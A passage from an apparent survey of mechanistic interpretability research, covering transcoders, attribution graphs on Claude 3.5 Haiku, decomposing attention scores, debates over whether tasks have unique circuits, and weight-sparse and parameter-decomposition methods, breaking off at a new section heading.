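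They also used a circuit to repair a classifier. They trained it on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. Its circuit had 67 features. The researchers read examples for each one, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero.

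They tested the resulting classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
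| 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features ablated, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The repair nearly matched a classifier trained on labelled biographies of male nurses and female professors, even though it used none of these itself. This is good evidence that the feature labels were accurate enough to be useful. However, the people judging the features had designed the dataset and knew that gender was the problem. A bias that nobody suspected would be harder to recognise in a list of features.

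### Transcoders

Autoencoder features describe what goes into an MLP layer and what comes out, but not what the layer does in between. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates another feature after the layer. Patching can show this effect on one prompt, but on another prompt English surnames might activate the later feature too, or the Polish surname feature might have no effect. The first feature affects the second through many nonlinear neurons, so the weights alone are not enough to determine how the two features interact across prompts.

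Transcoders, which Turner and colleagues later used in their one-layer model, avoid this problem. They have the same form as sparse autoencoders, but learn to turn the MLP layer's input into its output:

loss = |MLP output − transcoder output|² + λ × sum of fᵢ

Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream. Its direct contribution to a feature j in a later layer, at the same token position, is:

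contribution = activation of i × (decoder vector of i · encoder vector of j)

Only the activation depends on the prompt. If the dot product is 0.5, an activation of 4 contributes 2, and an activation of 1 contributes 0.5. A researcher can therefore use the weights alone to list the features that could activate j on any prompt.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested this by trying to infer what features in GPT-2 small respond to without reading the text that activates them. They traced one feature back to earlier features for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket, and guessed that it responds to semicolons in academic citations. The text that activated the feature most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

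They also returned to the greater-than task. In an important MLP layer, a handful of transcoder features recovered most of the model's performance, and it took many more neurons to match them. These features were active on years in a certain range and raised the logits of later years. But even the full transcoder performed worse than the original layer, and adding the 24th-ranked feature made performance drop sharply.

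### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this method at Anthropic to whole models. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

reconstructed MLP output at layer L = sum over layers k up to L of (decoder from k to L × features of layer k)

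Training a cross-layer transcoder minimises the total reconstruction error across all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The resulting explanations are shorter than those from a separate transcoder for each layer. With separate transcoders, the graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. For one prompt of this kind, the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But if the original model builds up the Copenhagen signal layer by layer, the shorter graph misrepresents how it works.

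The largest version had 30 million features and stood in for the MLP layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Building an attribution graph for one prompt takes seven steps:

1. Replace the MLP layers. Run the prompt through the original model and find which transcoder features are active at each token position, typically a hundred or more.
2. Freeze the attention patterns, and the numbers that normalisation divides by, at their values from that run.
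3. Add error nodes. At each layer and position, add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's. The rebuilt model's output now matches the original's exactly on this prompt.
4. Compute the edges. With attention and normalisation frozen, each feature's total input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, as in the path expansion of Elhage and colleagues.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
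6. Group features that have the same role on this prompt, and label each group.
7. Change the groups' activations in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

An edge from source s to target t has the value:

edge = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight is a sum over every path from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, the edge between them has a value of 4 × 0.5 = 2. If another feature contributes 1 and an error node contributes −0.5, the "Texas" feature's total input is 2.5.

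Pruning must also account for indirect effects. Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of a node's incoming edges and scale them to add up to 1, so "Dallas" supplies 2/3.5, or 57%, of the input to "Texas". They then multiply these shares along each path from a node to the output and add up the results to get the node's influence. If "Texas" supplies 40% of the input to a "say Austin" feature, which supplies half the input to the output, "Dallas" has an influence of 11% through that path. Pruning usually removes about nine tenths of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by about 20%.

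Researchers group features by hand. In one prompt, the model had to form the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", and three features responded to "Digital" in different contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the answer, so the researchers treated the three features as one group. Automatic grouping methods did not work well enough for every case.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found signs that the model both works out that the state is Texas and uses a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activate a group of "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both raise the logit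 for "Austin", partly through "say Austin" features. Another path runs from "Dallas" to "Austin" without going through "Texas".

The team then set the activations of these groups in the original model to negative multiples of their normal values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave an answer that was not a capital.

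In a more specific test, the team replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and recorded the "California" features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Simply damaging the network would probably not produce California's capital, so this is strong evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step. Swapping in other places also changed the answer, though the features for places that are not US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly.

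In these intervention experiments, effects on the answer are better evidence than effects on other features. The intervention holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so any feature before that layer is guaranteed to change as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues also usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

### Rhymes, sums and languages

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" there made the model write a line ending in "habit", but the same kind of intervention at other tokens had no effect. The features also influenced words before the rhyme, such as "like". In 25 other poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected a chosen final word, and the model ended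 its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the word.

For 36 + 59, the graph has two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, with a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing those for the final 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2, so the expected answer was 92. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

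Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models use the clock algorithm to add. Ameisen and colleagues consider the two paths to be essentially low- and high-precision versions of that method. However, some important features, such as one for numbers that start with 9, don't correspond to waves.

Some features work in several languages. When the model gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the three graphs share many features. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in the right language each time, although the new features had to be about four times as active as normal.

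### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Without error nodes, the best replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. This test left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

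Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the share of the input to influential nodes that comes from features and prompt tokens. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces all the way back to prompt tokens. For one example prompt, the scores were:

| Replacement | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
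| cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The replacement score is lower because errors compound with each step. If 80% of the input at each of two steps comes from known sources, only 64% of the output traces back to the prompt. Separate transcoders probably did so much worse on this score because their paths are longer.

In some graphs, error nodes hide almost everything. One prompt used scrambled spelling to request malware, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell what triggered the refusal.

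A low error also doesn't guarantee that the replacement works the same way as the original. The team made matching changes to both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Graphs are therefore more reliable for short connections than for long ones.

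By default, a graph shows only active features, although the answer can depend on a feature being inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" features are active unless other features, such as those for well-known people, suppress them. To find this circuit, the researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

Features may also be too narrow. The model completed twelve prompts with "during", but no feature was active on all twelve. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. Ameisen and colleagues say that MLP neurons could replace transcoder features in the same procedure, and some researchers have since gone back to tracing circuits made of neurons.

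### Why a head attends where it does

Freezing the attention patterns makes the edges simple but leaves the patterns unexplained. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph for this prompt shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally" but not why the model attended to it, which is the interesting part of induction. Olsson and colleagues could explain this step in much smaller models, so for this behaviour the graph explains less than earlier work did.

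Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this gap. Because queries and keys are linear functions of the residual stream, describing the stream with features at both positions splits a head's attention score into pairs:

score = sum over pairs of (activation of i at query × activation of j at key × fit of i and j) + remaining terms

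The fit is (direction of i)ᵀ Qᵀ K (direction of j), where Q and K are the head's query and key matrices. The remaining terms involve constants and reconstruction errors. Suppose the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the text ends in "Aunt Mary". If a "Mary" feature at the end has an activation of 2, a "token after Mary" feature on "Sue" has an activation of 3, and their fit is 0.5, the pair would add 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. The researchers found this pair and a separate one that matched names of aunts and uncles.

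They also needed to know which heads carried each edge. An edge between transcoder features can span several layers. With twelve heads per layer, information crossing three layers can take 13³, or 2,197, routes, because at each layer it can pass through any head or skip the layer. They therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. The drawback is that effects through the MLP layers are no longer linear.

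For the Sally prompt, one set of heads first marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. This resembles the two-step induction circuit, but it matches on meaning as well as exact tokens. Reversing the "name of aunt or uncle" feature in the keys of 3% to 10% of the heads made the model stop repeating "Sally" and predict common names for aunts instead. Fewer than half as many heads were needed when the attention of all the others was held fixed, which suggests that the other heads otherwise compensate for the change (self-repair).

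The method also explained how the model answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The model picked option B, 1945, because certain heads attended to the option that carried "correct answer" features. Moving those features to another option shifted the model's answer. It remained unclear how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid part of the path.

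To answer yes-or-no questions such as whether a banana is yellow, the model used two sets of attention heads. One set attended to "banana" when the stated colour was right, and the other when it was wrong. There was no clear sign that the model first recalled the banana's colour and then compared it with the stated one. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

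An attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among positions, so explaining why it attends to one position may also require explaining why it attends less to the others. Kamath and colleagues' method can calculate the scores for every position, but a researcher still has to search them by hand for the important negative ones.

Other groups have decomposed attention scores without using Anthropic's features. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identified low-dimensional signals that one part of a model writes and an attention head reads to compute where to attend. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) found interpretable directions in the queries and keys of Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, and calculated how much each contributes to the attention scores.

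### Open tools and work on other models

Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outsiders can't repeat its case studies directly, but they can apply the method to open models. Anthropic released a library for this, *circuit-tracer*, written by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski of its fellowship programme. It builds attribution graphs, displays them in a browser and lets users test them by changing features. It needs already trained transcoders, and training them is the step that takes the most compute. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides open code for both training cross-layer transcoders and building the graphs.

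The best independent support for any of the Claude findings concerns addition. Nikankin and colleagues had already found, by studying neurons in other language models, that these models add by combining several rough rules. Most other work has extended the method to new kinds of model:

- *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds graphs for models that process both images and text, using a separate transcoder for each layer. People still derive the final circuit by hand.
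- *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applies transcoder circuits to models trained on data from individual biological cells.
- *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces only the difference between a base model and the reasoning model made from it. The base model's own computation stays in the background, which makes the graph simpler but means it can't fully explain an answer.

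*DifFRACT* (2026) is closer to a replication because it repeats its own tests on several image generators. In the first, FLUX.1[schnell], influence moved during generation from the part of the network that processes text to the part that processes the image. The same shift appeared in FLUX.1[dev] and, more weakly, in SD3.5-medium. *DifFRACT* also used the graphs to choose which features to change when correcting the generators' colour biases. In SD3.5-medium, this worked better than choosing features that tended to be active together, but still destroyed a third of the objects in the pictures.

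## From 2025: Whether a task has a single circuit

An attribution graph describes what a model does on one prompt, whereas "the IOI circuit", common shorthand for Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification, refers to a whole task. The phrase implies that the model handles every such sentence in the same way, and that a good enough search would find one particular subgraph. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this assumption the functional anisotropy hypothesis, which holds that each function of a network has a unique, or nearly unique, mechanism with a privileged place in the network's structure.

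The same paper gives a counterexample. Two subgraphs both do the indirect object task with perfect accuracy, but their overlap is only 4.1%. For circuits made of edges, the overlap is:

overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one of them

Two circuits with 100 edges each, 50 of them in common, have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested whether explanations are unique in networks small enough for researchers to list the candidates. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of parameter values. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if no other explanation passes the same tests.

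The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Simpler logic gates can produce XOR in several ways, including:

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The researchers ran every subgraph as a separate network and found 85 that gave only right answers. They then looked for logic gates that fit each neuron's activations, and often found more than one. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one input is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if anything above 0.5 counts as "on", but an AND gate if the cut-off is 1.5. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

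They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold each algorithm's variables. They found 159 assignments of variables to neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that started with algorithms. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once lowered the count of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

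These totals exaggerate the disagreement, because adding a harmless edge to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. But calling a neuron an AND gate and calling it an OR gate are different claims about what it computes. A simple cut-off is also enough to produce the ambiguity, without the unrestricted maps in Sutter and colleagues' proof.

The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Language models have too many subgraphs to list, so studies of them compare samples of circuits instead.

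### Different circuits for the same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task in which the model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and has to predict the target. They drew the words from four bands according to how often they occur in Pythia's training text, and matched the bands for word length. Each band was one condition, and a fifth condition mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, three times per condition with new words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

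| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the gap was statistically reliable in all five models. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words also had more edges. But the circuits worked almost as well on other bands as on their own, so the differences in edges don't show that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between edges and performance phantom specialization.

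They also swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This result is strong evidence for a shared mechanism because it doesn't depend on the circuits ACDC found.

Another test started from a core of edges found in all five conditions. Adding a band's own edges to this core improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on that band. This result is harder to interpret because in every model the improvement matches the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, so the added edges may have included some that several bands share. Shared edges would improve accuracy on the other bands anyway.

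To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the team trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from a memorised table when given another. Ablation confirmed that six of the models used different parts for the two rules. In those six, circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

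On subject–verb agreement, circuits from different bands again differed in structure but transferred well. But circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, so that pattern may be specific to copying. The study covers only Pythia models, and it treats an edge as the same at every token position, so it could miss differences between positions.

### Keeping edges that the search rejected

Suppose a search keeps the edge from head A to head B but rejects the edges from A to C and D. Edge-level evaluation sends A's normal output only to B and patches the other two edges. Source-level evaluation sends A's normal output to B, C and D, because A belongs to the circuit.

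Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the two methods on the core of edges found in all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, the core's accuracy was 85 percentage points higher at source level (about 0.97) than at edge level (0.12). In Pythia-70M, it was 22 points higher. The core is a deliberately incomplete circuit, however. The full circuits in Pythia-1.4B already averaged 0.88 at edge level, so source-level evaluation could add at most 12 points to their accuracy.

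Edge-level scores are sometimes higher than source-level scores. Miller and colleagues found that ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the faithfulness of the indirect object circuit. Edge-level evaluation is still the better test of a claim about particular edges, because it keeps only those edges.

### One faithful circuit with two mechanisms

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied the opposite problem. They deliberately mixed two tasks in one dataset and searched for a single circuit. One task was addition. The other was entity binding, in which the prompt lists several objects and the box that holds each one, and the model has to name the object in a particular box. These are the faithfulness scores for circuits with 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B:

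| Data used for the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed data was faithful to both tasks, although neither single-task circuit worked on the other task. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The search had combined two mechanisms, and the high faithfulness scores did not reveal this.

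The same thing could happen within one task if a model handles some examples differently from others. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as indirect object sentences with three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. They counted a transfer as failed if faithfulness fell by more than the measurement noise. The table shows the number of variant pairs across three models.

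| Task | Both directions work | One direction works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred both ways, but 101 of the pairs come from entity binding, so the total mostly reflects that task. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. Transfer weakened steadily as the distance between the positions increased.

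### Why the two results are compatible

Suppose heads X and Y both copy the right name, and either is enough. One search may keep X and another Y, giving two circuits for one mechanism. Now suppose instead that the model uses X for active sentences and Y for passive ones, with a different procedure for each. A search on a mixture of sentences keeps both heads and returns one faithful circuit containing two mechanisms. Testing a circuit that contains only X on passive sentences distinguishes the two cases, because the circuit works only in the first.

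The studies also differed in what they varied. Copying a rare word takes the same steps as copying a common one, but finding the eighth object in a list may take different steps from finding the first.

But a failed transfer doesn't prove there are two mechanisms. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on rarer words. Every other test suggested a single mechanism, so the circuits for common words had probably lost edges needed only for the harder prompts. Many of the 86 one-way pairs could have the same explanation. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are much better evidence for separate mechanisms.

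### Families of prompts

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) avoided averaging by tracing a circuit for each prompt in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Their method, ACC++, starts from the parts of the model that directly affect the answer. When a head attends to a token, ACC++ splits the output of each earlier part into pieces along the directions that the head's query and key weights respond to. It then removes the most important pieces until the head's attention falls below a threshold. The removed pieces, called signals, become the edges of the circuit, and ACC++ repeats the process for the heads that sent them. It needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompt.

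On the indirect object task, the circuits formed clusters. In GPT-2 small, the clusters depended on the order of the names, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the circuit relies mainly on the position of the repeated name. In Pythia-160M, they depended on smaller changes in wording. The same heads received different signals in different clusters, so two circuits can contain the same heads and still work differently. When Franco and colleagues gave models the task in several languages, the models reused many of the same parts, but the signals were often specific to one language.

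Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that this study did not test whether a circuit from one family of prompts works on another. Some of the families may therefore be phantom specialization too.

### Consistent or specific, but not both

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* asked whether a circuit recurs across examples of a task (consistency) and whether it differs from the circuits for other tasks (specificity). The researchers tested six tasks on five models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit was every unit that appeared for at least half the examples. They then measured:

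consistency = average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit

specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating another task's circuit

| Units | Attribution method | Median consistency | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
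| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent, but ablating one task's circuit damaged other tasks almost as much. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. Each block contains thousands of neurons, so removing a whole block is likely to damage almost anything the model does. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. Learned features in Gemma-2-2B gave similar results to neurons.

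Consistency can be low even if the model uses the same mechanism for every example. A feature for "Mary", for instance, can't help with a sentence about Alice. On the indirect object task in Gemma-2-2B, ablating the features common to most examples left accuracy at 100%, while ablating each example's own features made the right name far less likely. The researchers concluded that the common features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name vary between examples.

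For heads and MLP blocks, changing the attribution method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. For neurons, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.16, though circuits for different tasks usually had almost no neurons in common. A list of parts from one method is therefore weak evidence about which parts a task needs.

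In OLMo-2-1B, consistency was highest in the first 32 billion training tokens. At that stage, parts that recurred in at least 95% of examples made up 44% to 67% of each example's circuit, depending on the task. Most of the decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. But the model's accuracy on most tasks was near chance until the final stage of training, so the early consistency can't show that it had a stable way of solving them.

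### Replies

One reply is that uniqueness doesn't matter, because someone who wants to predict or change a model's behaviour can use any explanation that works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* compares this with physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe different quantities but predict the same results. The comparison only partly supports the reply, because those two theories make the same predictions for every experiment, while two circuits that match on a set of prompts may predict different results when someone disables a head that only one of them contains.

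Bayat Makou and colleagues propose treating circuits with the same function as an equivalence class, and each search finds one member of it. Researchers would describe what the members share and test each circuit on every condition before claiming that two mechanisms differ. The study shows that repeated searches return different edges and that different subgraphs can do the same job. It doesn't establish that the model contains several independent pathways. To establish that, researchers would need to ablate several circuits together.

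They also recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that most of them find. Keeping only edges that every search finds is too strict. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges found in all five conditions recovered 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, while those found in at least three recovered nearly all of it.

Combining searches removes noise but can also merge mechanisms, as Rai and colleagues' mixed dataset shows. They therefore cluster the examples by their attribution scores first, then find a circuit for each cluster. This mostly separated the two variants in the seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, and in four of those pairs the resulting circuits were clearly specialised. Outside these seven pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups, so the method works best where the difference between variants is already large.

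Researchers can also compare algorithms instead of edges. Tigges and colleagues found that the steps of the indirect object algorithm persisted in Pythia while individual heads changed roles, so one description could cover many circuits. But choosing the simplest algorithm doesn't guarantee a unique answer, since the two formulas for XOR are about equally simple. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests a stricter form of causal abstraction, in which an explanation must account for all the network's internal states and justify leaving any part out.

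*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* raises the possibility of a "soft" circuit that varies between inputs. One version would list how often each part appears across inputs, instead of including or excluding it. This would preserve some of the variation that is lost in a single circuit, but it would not show which parts work together. For example, two heads that each appear in half the examples might always appear together or never appear together.

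## From 2025: The dispute over units and complete reverse engineering

Whether a circuit looks consistent or specific depends heavily on the parts it is made of, and every choice so far has had a serious drawback. Attention heads and whole MLP layers each do many jobs at once. Transcoder features are easier to read, but they belong to a substitute network, and attribution graphs need error nodes to account for its errors. Since 2025, researchers have proposed three other options: training networks whose weights are simple enough to read, splitting an existing network's weights into components, and going back to individual neurons.

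### Training with almost every weight at zero

In an ordinary transformer, each MLP neuron can read from and write to every number in the residual stream. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes models trained without most of these connections. After each training step, the training procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps every weight at first, then gradually fewer, until only about one in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many parts of the stream, so training tends to give each concept its own place.

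The models learned from Python code. The team wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask that removes as many nodes as possible while keeping the task loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Each node is very small, such as one neuron or one number in a head's query, key or value. The team fixed removed nodes at their average over the whole training text. This is stricter than the method of Wang and colleagues, who averaged over similar prompts.

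The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ("dense") models with the same loss on the training text. The one for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. At the end of the string, the head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which raises the logit of the matching mark.

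A second circuit decides whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another head checks whether the average is above a threshold. The same number of open brackets gives a lower average in a longer list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than one among 10. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail to close long nested lists, and it did, even without pruning. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting an unexpected error on new inputs is better evidence for an explanation than a high faithfulness score.

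If the total number of weights stays the same, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its loss on ordinary text. Adding weights while keeping the same number nonzero improves both, but the team has struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think these models are unlikely ever to match the leading ones. Reading the circuits is also slow. The team spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple.

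Researchers have tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every attention and MLP layer. Training pushes the pair to reproduce the dense model's output even when the computation switches from one model to the other partway through. The results are preliminary. Like a transcoder, the sparse model is a substitute for the original, so its errors matter in the same way.

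It is also unclear how much of a sparse model is readable outside the chosen circuits. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested single weights and found explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones, far more than in Pythia-70M, a dense model. The paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable. When 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, this puts the total close to 100% even if none of the nonzero weights can be explained, so the fraction of nonzero weights with explanations is the more informative measure.

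### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition splits the weights of an already trained network into a sum of components, chosen so that any one input needs only a few of them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey revised it later that year in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*.

Suppose a weight matrix turns the input (x, y) into (2x, 3y). Here are two ways to split it:

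| | First component | Second component | Needed for input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split A | (2x, 0) | (0, 3y) | first only |
| Split B | (x + 1.5y, x + 1.5y) | (x − 1.5y, −x + 1.5y) | both |

Both splits add up to the original matrix. If x and y are rarely active together, split A describes the computation better, because most inputs use only one of its components.

The first version of the method used gradients to estimate which components mattered for each input. It then ran the network with only the top few and trained the components so that the output stayed the same. The revised version uses the simplest possible components, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. A small extra network gives every component an importance between 0 and 1 on each input. Training then multiplies each component by a random number between its importance and 1, and minimises a loss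 of roughly this form:

loss = |original weights − sum of components|² + α × change in output under the random multipliers + λ × sum of importances

The first term makes the components add up to the real network. The second makes sure the network can do without the components rated unimportant, and the third keeps the number of important ones low. When two components can back each other up, some draws of the random multipliers weaken both, so training can't rate both as unimportant.

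This method is appealing because it describes the network's own weights, without a separate model of its activations. However, the 2025 papers mainly tested it on toy networks with known mechanisms, which are very different from large language models. A later version called VPD is also relevant to the third proposal. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, points out that VPD found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If those layers had many more mechanisms than neurons, the count should have been higher, though it presumably also depends on how finely the method splits the weights.

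### Back to neurons

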